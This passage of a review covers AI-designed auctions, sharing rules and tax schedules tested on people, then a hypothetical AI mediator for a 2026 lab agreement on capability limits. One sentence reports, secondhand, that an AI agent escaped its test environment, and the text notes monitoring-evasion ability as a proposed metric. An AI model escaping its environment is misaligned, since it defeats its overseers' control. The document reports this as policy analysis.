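RegretNet's incentive for bidders to bid honestly is also at risk, since it too was learned from the sample. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 overview, warns that both revenue and incentives can deteriorate sharply when the bidder population changes.

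Duan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design*, remove the second risk. Their system, AMenuNet, learns the settings of a weighted form of VCG, which chooses the allocation *A* with the highest value of

Σ wᵢ bᵢ(A) + λ(A)

where *bᵢ(A)* is what bidder *i* bids for that allocation, *wᵢ* is the bidder's weight and λ(A) is a bonus for the allocation. Payments follow the same logic as in VCG. The network sets the weights, the bonuses and the menu of possible allocations without seeing the bids. Bidders therefore can't change these settings by lying, and honesty remains their best policy whatever their values are.

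With one buyer and one item, for example, the network could add a bonus of 0.5 to the outcome in which the seller keeps the item. The buyer would then get the item only by bidding more than 0.5, and would pay 0.5. If the buyer's value turned out never to exceed 0.4, the seller would earn nothing. A bad forecast lowers this kind of mechanism's revenue, but it doesn't give buyers a reason to lie.

The guarantee narrows the choice of rules. Duan and colleagues note that systems like RegretNet can generally earn more, although the hidden regret in some of them makes the comparison less clear. AMenuNet also has to learn a short menu, because there are more than a million ways (4¹⁰) to divide ten items among three bidders when any item can go unsold.

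The 2025 paper *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* used language models to write auction rules as code. It warns that a rule may fit only the distribution used to score it. Averaging each rule's scores over three distributions did not solve this, which is unsurprising because the average does not protect against a fourth distribution.

Two tests used more realistic changes. *Learn then Decide*, a 2025 paper, set prices for one type of licence in an American radio spectrum auction using bids on five other types. Its method outperformed a standard statistical estimate, but by less as more bidders took part in each round. Bids on other types are presumably most useful when there are few bids on the new licence. Bids were broadly similar across the types, so this was a fairly small change.

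*MIRT*, an October 2026 paper, describes a system that uses a VCG-type rule to choose among a limited range of possible online feeds that include adverts. When the researchers varied the distribution of advertisers' bids, MIRT still produced much more total value than the alternatives, even with a range of only 32 feeds. It also collected the most in payments under each of three quite different bid distributions. Part of the reason may be that it is designed to maximize total value, which VCG can do without a forecast of the bids.

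### When the number of bidders changes

RegretNet works only for the number of bidders and items it was trained with. *A Permutation-Equivariant Neural Network Architecture For Auction Design* (2020) describes a network without that restriction. After training with one bidder and five items, it did well with two to ten items, but not when the number of bidders changed. The paper attributes this to the complex interactions between bidders.

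Duan and colleagues report that AMenuNet generalises well to different numbers of bidders and items. Its honesty guarantee holds for any number of either. Ivanov and colleagues also tested RegretFormer on auctions of unfamiliar sizes, but You and colleagues found regret that its original search had missed, so any low regret measured by that search is hard to trust.

### When participants distort the data

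If buyers expect a seller to use this year's bids to set next year's prices, they have a reason to bid low now, even if bidding their true value would be best in each auction taken alone.

*Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the related problem of sharing resources when payments are unacceptable, as when a charity distributes food. A simple rule, proportional fairness, maximises the product of everyone's benefits, but people can gain by misreporting what they need. The paper's network, ExS-Net, discourages this by withholding a small part of the resources.

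They trained one version on honest reports and another on reports from agents who had lied to exploit the proportional rule. They then tested both on honest agents' true preferences, using two agents and two resources.

| Rule | Product of benefits | Average gain from the best lie | Share of resources used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | 0.080 | 0.0037 | 57% |
| ExS-Net, honest training data | 0.072 | 0.0004 | 55% |
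| ExS-Net, dishonest training data | 0.070 | 0.0005 | 55% |
| Partial allocation | 0.022 | 0 | 26% |

The dishonest data did little harm, but the true and false values all lay between 0.1 and 1, so the network never received values outside its training range. Partial allocation, a rule designed by hand, needs no data and makes honesty exactly optimal, but it leaves most of the usable resources unused. A designer might still prefer partial allocation for participants nobody has observed if manipulation would be very harmful.

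### Planning for the worst case

A seller who has no data on buyers may still know some limits, such as that a buyer's value lies between 1 and 100. Robust mechanism design chooses the rule that does best in the worst case over a whole set of possible distributions. The choice depends on how the seller measures "worst". Hartline compares three measures for a seller with one item and one buyer, and with a range of 1 to 100 his formulas give these results:

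| What the seller protects | Lowest average revenue | Lowest share of the best possible revenue | Largest loss against the best possible revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum revenue | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| Share of the best possible revenue | 0.18 | 18% | 82 |
| Loss against the best possible revenue | 0 | 0% | 37 |

To protect minimum revenue, the seller charges 1, which every buyer accepts, but a buyer who would have paid 100 also pays only 1. To limit the largest loss, the seller picks a random price between 37 and 100, and earns nothing from buyers who would pay less than 37.

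The middle row uses random prices over the whole range. The seller charges 1 with probability 0.18, and otherwise draws a higher price *p* with probability density 0.18/*p*. A buyer with value *v* pays 0.18 + 0.18(*v* − 1) on average, which is 0.18*v*. The seller therefore gets an average of 18 per cent of any buyer's value, whereas a seller who knew the value could charge all of it.

The guaranteed share is 1/(1 + ln *h*), where *h* is the ratio of the highest possible value to the lowest. If the seller can narrow the range to between 1 and 10, the share rises to 30 per cent, so even rough knowledge of the buyers helps considerably. The guarantee fails if the range is wrong, and in an unprecedented situation the seller may have to guess the range.

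Competition is a better substitute for data. If *n* bidders' values come independently from the same unknown distribution, a second-price auction with no minimum price earns at least 1 − 1/*n* of the highest possible revenue. That is half with two bidders and 90 per cent with ten. (The distribution has to satisfy a technical condition called regularity, which many common ones do.)

The proof of the guarantee combines two facts. A second-price auction with *n* bidders earns at least as much as the best possible auction with *n* − 1, so adding a bidder raises revenue at least as much as setting the ideal minimum price. Losing one of *n* similar bidders reduces the best possible auction's revenue by at most 1/*n*.

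Actual losses may be smaller. With two bidders whose values are uniform from 0 to 1, the plain auction earns 0.333 on average and the best one earns 0.417, so the plain auction gets 80 per cent of the best revenue. It gets the same share if values run from 0 to 0.4, where a minimum price of 0.5 would have prevented any sale. But no auction designed without knowing the distribution can guarantee more than 55.6 per cent for two bidders under every regular distribution, so the worst-case loss remains large.

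Buyers can also lose out. *From Optimization to Satisficing*, a 2026 paper, notes that sellers who plan for the worst case tend to focus on buyers with high values. It examines an alternative in which the seller sets a revenue target and minimises the worst shortfall from it.

All of these results assume that participants recognise their best report and choose it. Real people may not see why honest reporting is in their interest under VCG, or may care about fairness as well as their own payoff. To allow for this, other researchers have trained mechanisms on virtual players (neural networks that imitate people) and then tested the mechanisms on real participants.

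## AI-designed sharing rules tested on people

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used AI to design rules for sharing money in a group. They trained the rules on virtual players, then had people vote on the rules. They also trained one rule without records of how people play, so the work is an unusually direct test of whether AI can manage without examples.

### The investment game

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used a game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a sharing rule divides it among the players.

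Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and A, B and C have 4 each. The rich player puts in 5, A puts in 4, B puts in 2 and C puts in nothing. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6, and three standard rules would divide it as follows.

| | Rich player | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins put in | 5 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0 |
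| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction put in | 4.4 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 0 |

With equal shares, a player who puts in a coin gets back only 0.4 of it. C therefore ends the round with 8.4 coins, while A, who gave everything, has 4.4. If everyone copies C, the group has 22 coins instead of the 35.2 it could have had. The libertarian rule removes the temptation to keep coins, because each coin returns 1.6 to the player who gave it, but the rich player stays far ahead. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards people for giving a large part of what they have, but the rich player in the example puts in 5 coins and gets back only 4.4.

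In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time when players received equal shares and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players in unequal groups soon learned to contribute more, but the rich player did not. A popular rule has to keep the rich player contributing and also satisfy the three poorer players, who have three of the four votes.

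### Training a rule on virtual players

Koster and colleagues call their method Democratic AI, because the system's only goal is to win votes. It works as follows:

1. The researchers record people playing the game under various rules. The main training set contained 4,809 ten-round games.
2. They train virtual players on these records. Each is a neural network with a memory, which sees everyone's coins, contributions and payouts and predicts how much one player will contribute next.
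3. A second network learns to divide the fund. It plays simulated games with four virtual players, and training adjusts it to win more of their votes against a rival rule.
4. New people play under the resulting rule and a rival, and vote.
5. The researchers add the new games to their records and repeat the process.

The virtual players also need a way to vote. In pilot games, the best predictor of people's votes was their payout relative to the coins they had received. The probability of a vote for rule A over rule B is therefore

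p(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.4(a − b)))

where *a* and *b* are the player's payouts under each rule, divided by the coins the player receives per round and added up over ten rounds. Suppose A pays a player 4 coins more than B over the whole game. A player who receives 4 coins per round would vote for A with a probability of 80 per cent, and one who receives 10 coins with a probability of 64 per cent.

For the rival in training, the researchers held a simulated tournament among 100 mixtures of the standard rules, which the liberal egalitarian rule won.

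The resulting rule matched none of the standard ones. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, it pays people according to the fraction of their coins they put in, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than about half. The researchers could describe the rule in these simple terms because they had given the network no memory, so its decisions depended only on the current round.

### How people voted

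The voters played ten rounds under each of two rules, in varying order and without an explanation of either. They then voted for the one they wanted to play again. A rule's chance of being used in a final paid block equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

| Rival | Voters | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
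| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The AI's rule won a larger share of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule when players received more equal numbers of coins. It won 64.5 per cent when everyone received 10 coins, 54.5 per cent under moderate inequality and 47.4 per cent under the greatest inequality. The last figure is not reliably different from half, so the most unequal groups showed no clear preference for the AI's rule over one that a person could have chosen without AI.

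The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour on virtual players and earned £2 for each vote they won. They reduced the rich player's payout less readily than the AI did, and gave the poorer players too little credit for contributing generously. The AI won 63.3 per cent of the vote, according to the study's preprint. The referees had far less practice than the network, which had about five million simulated games, though they also had a lifetime's experience of sharing. The voters didn't know which referee was human. They might have trusted the AI's rule less if they had, as the case of Cicero in Diplomacy suggests.

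Votes also make it possible to judge a result without a record of good outcomes, but they can let a majority exploit a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it is less serious here because the poorer players are the majority. In a dispute where the minority is poor, the same training goal could produce a much less attractive rule.

### Training without records of human play

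If people simply learn to maximise their own earnings, a designer can simulate them without recording anyone. Koster and colleagues tested this by training another rule in the same way on "rational players". Each of these starts with a random level of generosity, *g*, and contributes

c = e/(1 + exp(−g))

where *e* is the number of coins it receives. After each round, it moves *g* in the direction that would have increased its own earnings if the others had kept their contributions the same. How far it moves depends on a learning rate that varies from player to player.

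Of 736 new participants, 57.2 per cent preferred the rule trained on human play. Preferences were split about evenly among the 148 people in groups where every player received 10 coins, with 47.9 per cent preferring that rule. Among the remaining participants, whose groups received unequal amounts, 59.5 per cent preferred it.

The rule trained on rational players failed there because it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. When people played, the rich player quickly stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. Suppose the players receive 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins. If the rich player gives nothing and the others give everything, the fund grows to 9.6 coins, or 3.2 for each poorer player. If everyone gives everything, it grows to 25.6. A rule could then pay the rich player 13 coins, a gain of 3, and still leave 4.2 for each of the others.

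The simulated rich players presumably kept contributing longer than people did. Like DORA, the rule had learned the game's incentives but not how people react. This did little harm when endowments were equal, perhaps because the selfish and fair choices were then nearly the same.

The result is less favourable to simulation than it looks. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) explain in the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* that the rational players voted by the formula derived from human votes. The experiment therefore tests a designer who knows what people vote for but not how they play. A designer with no human data would probably have done worse.

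The goal also affects how much human data a designer needs. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a sharing rule on simulated players that learned in much the same way, but they aimed for the highest total earnings instead of the most votes. In each round of training, the players adapted to a fixed rule over ten steps. Training then changed the rule to increase what they earned while adapting. Groups of people with unequal endowments earned more in total under the trained rule than under the standard alternatives.

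Dropouts weakened that test by forcing the researchers to remove 39 per cent of the responses. Still, the result makes sense, because a rule only has to make contributing worthwhile to increase total earnings, but it also has to seem fair to win votes.

### A tax schedule from simulation

*The AI Economist* (2020) used a more elaborate simulation. Four simulated workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for income. An AI planner sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn to maximise their own welfare, while the planner learns to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. In simulation, the planner scored 16 per cent higher on that measure than the best alternative, a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

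The researchers then tested a fixed tax schedule from the simulations, without retraining, on more than 100 people in the United States who played for money. It balanced equality and productivity about as well as Saez's formula, and better than either US federal tax rates or no tax. It did better than Saez's formula on a second measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. But productivity varied a great deal between games, partly because some players blocked others or trapped them in corners, so the test could easily have missed a difference between the schedule and Saez's formula.

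The researchers also changed the simulated setup for the tests on people. They removed trading because they couldn't build an interface that people found usable, and they divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three because people earned much less than the simulated workers. They could make the second change only because they had watched people play. A planner who applied the original brackets to a new population would have charged most people the rates meant for the lowest incomes.

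### When a new rule changes behaviour

Records of human play may not predict how people will behave under a new rule, because people adapt to the rules they live under. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in 1976. His claim that past statistics are a poor guide to a new policy's effects is known as the Lucas critique.

In Koster and colleagues' first experiment, the rich player contributed about the same amount under equal shares whether the others had 2, 4 or 10 coins. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, rich players contributed clearly less when the others had less. A designer with records only from equal shares might therefore wrongly conclude that inequality doesn't affect what rich people contribute.

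Lucas wanted economists to model people's underlying goals, which should change less than their behaviour when the rules change. The rational players follow this approach, and their failure under inequality shows that the main difficulty for the designer is getting the goals right.

In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe a circular problem. Designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but they need people to play under that rule to build the model. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that models based on imitation and models based on incentives can both predict poorly outside their training data. Imitation also misses jumps from one equilibrium to another. Few people want a telephone when hardly anyone else has one, so records from that time are a poor guide to how fast demand will rise once enough people have one.

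One solution is to collect data repeatedly as the rule improves. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) began with a random rule for the investment game. In each cycle, new people played two games under the current rule and voted for the one they preferred. Because the rule was the same in both games, their votes reflected chance differences in how the games had gone. The researchers retrained the virtual players on all the games so far and used them to improve the rule. They limited how far the rule could change in each cycle, so that the virtual players would not have to predict behaviour too different from what they had learned.

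After seven cycles, the rule resembled the one from Democratic AI, although the researchers had used only about a quarter as many games. In a final test, it won 54.3 per cent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. That result was just short of statistical significance, but close to the 54.5 per cent Democratic AI achieved.

The cycles also let Balaguer and colleagues measure the problem Lucas described. Virtual players from earlier cycles were progressively worse at predicting later games. When predicting contributions in the fourth cycle, players from the second had an error about 23 per cent higher than the up-to-date players, and those from the third about 14 per cent higher. Some of this gap arose because the up-to-date players had trained on those same games and each cycle's players had more data than the last. But the pattern is also what one would expect if people were adapting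 to the changing rule.

### Predicting people under an untried rule

A later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), tested whether virtual players can predict behaviour under a rule missing from their training data. In the study's game, four people share a pool of 200 units. Each round, a rule hands out units from the pool, and each player decides how many to return and keeps the rest as earnings. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, but the pool can never hold more than 200, and an empty pool stays empty.

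If each player receives 50 units and returns 36, the pool fills up again and everyone earns 14. If two of the four return nothing, the pool falls to about 101. The players don't know how many rounds there will be.

Koster and colleagues first tried simple rules on groups of people. When everyone received equal amounts, only 5 per cent of games lasted the full 40 rounds. When players received units in proportion to what they had returned in the previous round, 60 per cent of games lasted, but never with all four players still active. Anyone who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, and so could never return anything again.

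The researchers then used virtual players to train an AI system to maximise total earnings. Under its rule, 65 per cent of games lasted 40 rounds, and all four players were still active in just over half of those. Total earnings were about 150 per cent higher than under the proportional rule, and the players shared them more equally.

The AI's rule cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, after which it made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller. Koster and colleagues used this second feature to write a much simpler rule, which gives player *i*

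eᵢ = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/Σc, where w = (R/200)²²

Here *R* is the number of units in the pool, *cᵢ* is what the player returned in the previous round, and Σc is the total that all players returned. The weight *w* determines how much of the pool the rule shares equally. When the pool holds 200 units, the rule shares them all equally. At 190 units, it shares 32 per cent equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned, and at 180 it shares only 10 per cent equally. Players who have dropped out therefore get another chance when the pool is nearly full, with a share large enough to be useful.

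The researchers chose the exponent 22 by trying many values on the virtual players, which had never trained on games under this rule. These simulations correctly predicted that it would do about as well as the AI's rule. In a test with 40 groups per rule, both rules produced higher total earnings than the proportional rule, and the simple rule divided earnings more equally than either of the others.

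This is encouraging evidence that virtual players can predict behaviour under an untried rule. But the rule combined familiar parts in a new way, since the training data included many games with different fixed mixtures of equal and proportional sharing. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) report in the preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, that the 537 training games also included some under an early version of the AI's rule. A rule that let players fine each other, for example, would be a harder test.

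The researchers used more human data to train a new AI rule, which produced higher total earnings than the simple rule but again shared them less equally. People still preferred the simple rule and rated it fairer and easier to understand. But the comparison favoured the simple rule because players had read an explanation of how it worked, while they were told only that the AI's rule aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. A group choosing a rule for the first time might reasonably give up some earnings for a rule its members can check.

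Koster and colleagues also had groups play three games in a row to see whether people would learn to exploit the AI's rule. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI's rule and fell under the proportional rule. This suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on people's inexperience, though three games give people little time to find a loophole.

In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) extended the approach to networks in which each player belongs to several overlapping pools. They too could replace a trained planner with simpler rules that did nearly as well. Their players were simulated and followed a fixed formula for changing strategy, so the rules still need to be tested on people.

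### Language models as virtual players

Virtual players trained on a single game can't play a different one, but a language model can at least read the instructions for any game and draw on its pretraining. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) studied how to make such a model's predictions carry over to games nobody has played.

They illustrate the difficulty with the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another. Suppose people give between $6 and $9 out of $20. An instruction to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 would reproduce this perfectly, but it would be impossible to follow with only $5 to share. An instruction to be "self-interested but fair" might fit the data equally well and still be useful in the new game. Both instructions would pass a test on held-back $20 offers, so a different game is needed to tell them apart.

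Manning and Horton began with a game in which two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20. Each player receives the amount they ask for, plus a bonus if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. They instructed copies of GPT-4o to take different numbers of these reasoning steps, and found the mixture of copies that best matched a sample of fewer than 200 human choices. They then tested this mixture on variants of the game. Instructions based on historical figures or personality types sometimes matched people in one variant but failed in others.

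The main test used 1,500 games picked at random from 883,320 newly generated ones, and 4,500 people played one game each. In the average game, the mixture gave the choices people made 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without special instructions did, 1.38 times as much as an equilibrium calculated for each game, and 1.48 times as much as a standard model of limited reasoning. Because the games were picked at random, the results are good evidence about all 883,320 games, but not about games of other types.

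The results are particularly relevant to situations without precedent because they concern people's first move in an unfamiliar game. But how well a sharing rule works also depends on how people react once they see how the rule affects them. Manning and Horton did not test such reactions or use their agents to design a rule. A designer could use such agents to discard bad rules early, but would still need to test the remaining ones with people.

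### Where repeated collection cannot help

Collecting new data under each new rule answers the Lucas critique fairly well when designers can repeat the situation cheaply with similar people. HCMD-zero took seven cycles, 1,656 participants and about $40,000. Balaguer and colleagues note that their method suits only situations where people can safely try unfinished rules. A city, for example, can't set its taxes at random for a year to see what residents do. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest starting from a rule that would be best for rational players, which should reduce the number of cycles. But the investment game shows that such a rule can still be bad for people, so even the first cycle carries some risk.

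Participants who know that the rule will learn from them may also try to influence it. In the investment game, rich players could hold back their coins in the early cycles so that the virtual players learn to contribute only in return for a large share. More cycles would give them more opportunities to do this.

Simulation can reveal problems that take too long to appear in experiments with people. The simulated workers in *The AI Economist* learned to reduce their tax bills by alternating between high and low incomes from one tax period to the next. People who play for five minutes may never discover this, but people who live under a tax for ten years and have accountants probably would.

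Collecting data repeatedly is least useful for decisions that people make only once. Each cycle creates precedents by having new groups play the same game under almost the same rule. Two governments negotiating their first agreement on a shared river can't first test seven versions of it on seven other pairs of governments. They could ask volunteers to play a game based on the river, but would then have to judge how closely the volunteers' behaviour resembles their own.

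## First-time agreements between institutions

Like two governments negotiating over a shared river, companies making a first agreement can't rehearse it. In November 2026, leading AI laboratories began publicly discussing a first agreement to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The discussion so far consists of posts by the companies' executives, so any role for an AI helper in it is hypothetical.

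### The proposed limits

OpenAI's chief scientist made the first proposal on 22 November, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better (Pachocki, 2026). A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −log *p* over a test text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

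Under Pachocki's plan, developers would commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve, and they want developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.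 Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh for an opening offer, but the limits would not bind anyone without the missing details.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss covers only pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores Kaplan used to make this point, from an index of overall capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had roughly the same loss, and GPT-4.5's was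 lower. The table applies two possible limits to these older OpenAI models.

| Model | Capability score | Stopped by a loss limit just above GPT-4.5's loss | Stopped by a score limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Yes | No |
| o1 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | 149 | No | Yes |

The loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through two more capable models.

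### Whether holding back pays

Players in the investment game knew what each choice would earn them. The laboratories don't know what one of them would get by exceeding a limit while the others kept to it, and they may well disagree about it. Suppose two laboratories each get 3 if both keep to the limit and 1 if both exceed it. If only one exceeds it, it gets *r* and the other gets 0.

| | B keeps to the limit | B exceeds it |
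|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, *r* |
| **A exceeds it** | *r*, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *p* is A's confidence that B will keep to the limit, A should keep to it when 3*p* is greater than *rp* + (1 − *p*). A needs to be more than 50 per cent confident if *r* is 2, and more than 67 per cent confident if *r* is 2.5. In both cases the laboratories have a coordination problem like Lewis's joint venture, and reassurance may be enough. Once *r* is above 3, A does better by exceeding the limit whatever B does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma and reassurance doesn't help.

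A company that expects the leader to lose control of its system will give *r* a low value, while one that expects the leader to capture the market will give it a high one. Nobody has past cases that would settle the question. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules are needed so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. Constantin reports them as saying that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment. This is some evidence about the 0 in the table, but little about *r*. An AI helper could work out what follows from each company's estimate, but it has no obvious way of showing which estimate is right.

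The number of parties also matters. Koster and colleagues' virtual players learned from thousands of games, and a wrong prediction about one player seldom ruined the result. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a helper has no large group to learn from, and a single refusal could make the agreement fail. But a helper can question five companies far more thoroughly than it could question five thousand residents.

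Pachocki hopes that the first limit will lead to a series of them. Each would then be a precedent for the next, as in Haller and Crawford's games. But those players could fail in early rounds and try again, and HCMD-zero could start from a random sharing rule. The laboratories might not get another try if the first limit turned out to be too high.

### A yardstick the parties can bend

Any common limit requires agreement on a unit of measurement, and even the unit is in dispute. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 6,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,600, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. A limit of 0.8 per token would stop only the second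 model, although neither is better. Dividing by characters instead gives both models an average loss of 0.2.

Such an adjustment is easy, as defenders of the proposal quickly replied, but the test text also has to be the same. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two published curves but not their heights.

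Even if the laboratories agreed on a text and a unit, they could still manipulate the result. Kaplan argues that a company could change its training in ways that make the loss worse without making the model weaker, and so easily stay within the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replies that pretraining perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but that a company could easily do it by deliberately worsening its score on a known text. Keeping the test text hidden would help against that particular method.

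In mechanism design terms, the limit is not incentive compatible. A laboratory could get around it without lying, by distorting what its loss measures and then reporting the number truthfully. RegretNet's training could search for profitable lies because each lie was a list of numbers, but nobody can list all the ways of training a model.

A limit can also push work elsewhere, even if everyone obeys it. Kaplan expects companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning if only pretraining is limited, and thinks this is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Stein-Perlman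 fears that these discoveries would accumulate and take effect suddenly when the limit ended. He would rather cap computing power or, failing that, delay the use of new models.

Some of these objections may serve the interests of the companies that raise them, as a naive per-token limit would constrain Anthropic first. But Kaplan's main point doesn't depend on Anthropic's position, because OpenAI's models illustrate it. A mediator would have to make this kind of judgement about every statement it received, whereas the Habermas Machine assumes that its users are sincere.

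### Nothing to train the helper on

DORA could learn Diplomacy because the rules gave every finished game a score, but an agreement on AI limits has no such score. Signatures are easy to count, but companies can sign the same text and interpret it differently. One laboratory could take "adequate safeguards" to mean a year of tests, and another a week. Training a mediator to maximise approval would favour such vague phrases, which is also why Low and colleagues' agents produced statements too vague to implement.

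It would be better to judge the limit by whether it prevented harm, but the evidence would come years later, if at all. If nothing went wrong, the limit might have worked, or the danger might have been smaller than people feared. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which a developer would need at each threshold. Negotiation benchmarks avoid this problem by assigning points to each contract term in advance.

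Researchers can score an AI helper on some parts of the work, such as whether it summarises a company's position accurately, notices contradictions in a draft, or finds a breach that they have planted in a set of records. These tasks recur in many negotiations even though each treaty is new. This partly reconciles Forethought's advice to automate tasks that come up often with its hopes for AI in one-off agreements.

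### What a helper could do

Forethought proposes automated negotiation tools that would help laboratories and nations find "mutually desirable alternatives to racing". The tools could explore many possible agreements and estimate how different coalitions would react to each.

In the laboratories' case, a draft would have to settle at least six matters: the metric, the first limit, the milestone for passing it, the treatment of reinforcement learning, the inspectors and the penalty. With four options for each, there are 4,096 possible packages (4⁶). A program could compare them all, though executives could not discuss that many. The helper would still need to ask the companies how they would trade one matter against another.

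It might also find that the two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. Pachocki's wording allows for "other measurements", and 凤凰网 lists the ones Kaplan wants alongside loss: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A rule to stop any model that crossed either limit in the table of OpenAI models would have applied to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3. People can see this from the published posts without AI, so a helper would be more useful if it could also take account of what the companies won't publish.

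Both have a great deal they won't publish. Pachocki acknowledges that releasing OpenAI's perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Forethought suggests AI systems that process private information in confidence, or serve as arms inspectors that could be trusted not to leak secrets. In the laboratories' case, such an inspector might work as follows:

1. The companies jointly appoint the inspector and agree on the exact questions, such as whether any model has crossed the limit.
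2. The inspector reads one company's records and asks for anything that seems to be missing.
3. It gives both companies its answers, along with an assessment of whether it had enough access.
4. The operator deletes the records, and the inspector repeats the work at the other company.

Even if the inspector never leaks a document, its answers can reveal private figures. If it told two companies the average of their losses, each could double the average and subtract its own loss to learn the other's. A yes-or-no answer about whether a loss exceeds some threshold reveals much less, but a company that could choose a new threshold each time could narrow the other's loss to about a thousandth of the original range (1/2¹⁰) with ten answers. The agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit their number.

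### Checking and enforcing

Confidential inspection already happens on a small scale with human evaluators. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had a high level of access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which it said was to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

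A rival reading the assessment has to take METR's word for much of it. An AI inspector that both companies trusted could reduce that problem by reading everything and revealing only a conclusion. But it could not have removed all the uncertainty. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. AI could plausibly help these evaluators search large volumes of records for inconsistencies, but it would be much less useful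 for finding a training run that the company kept out of the records.

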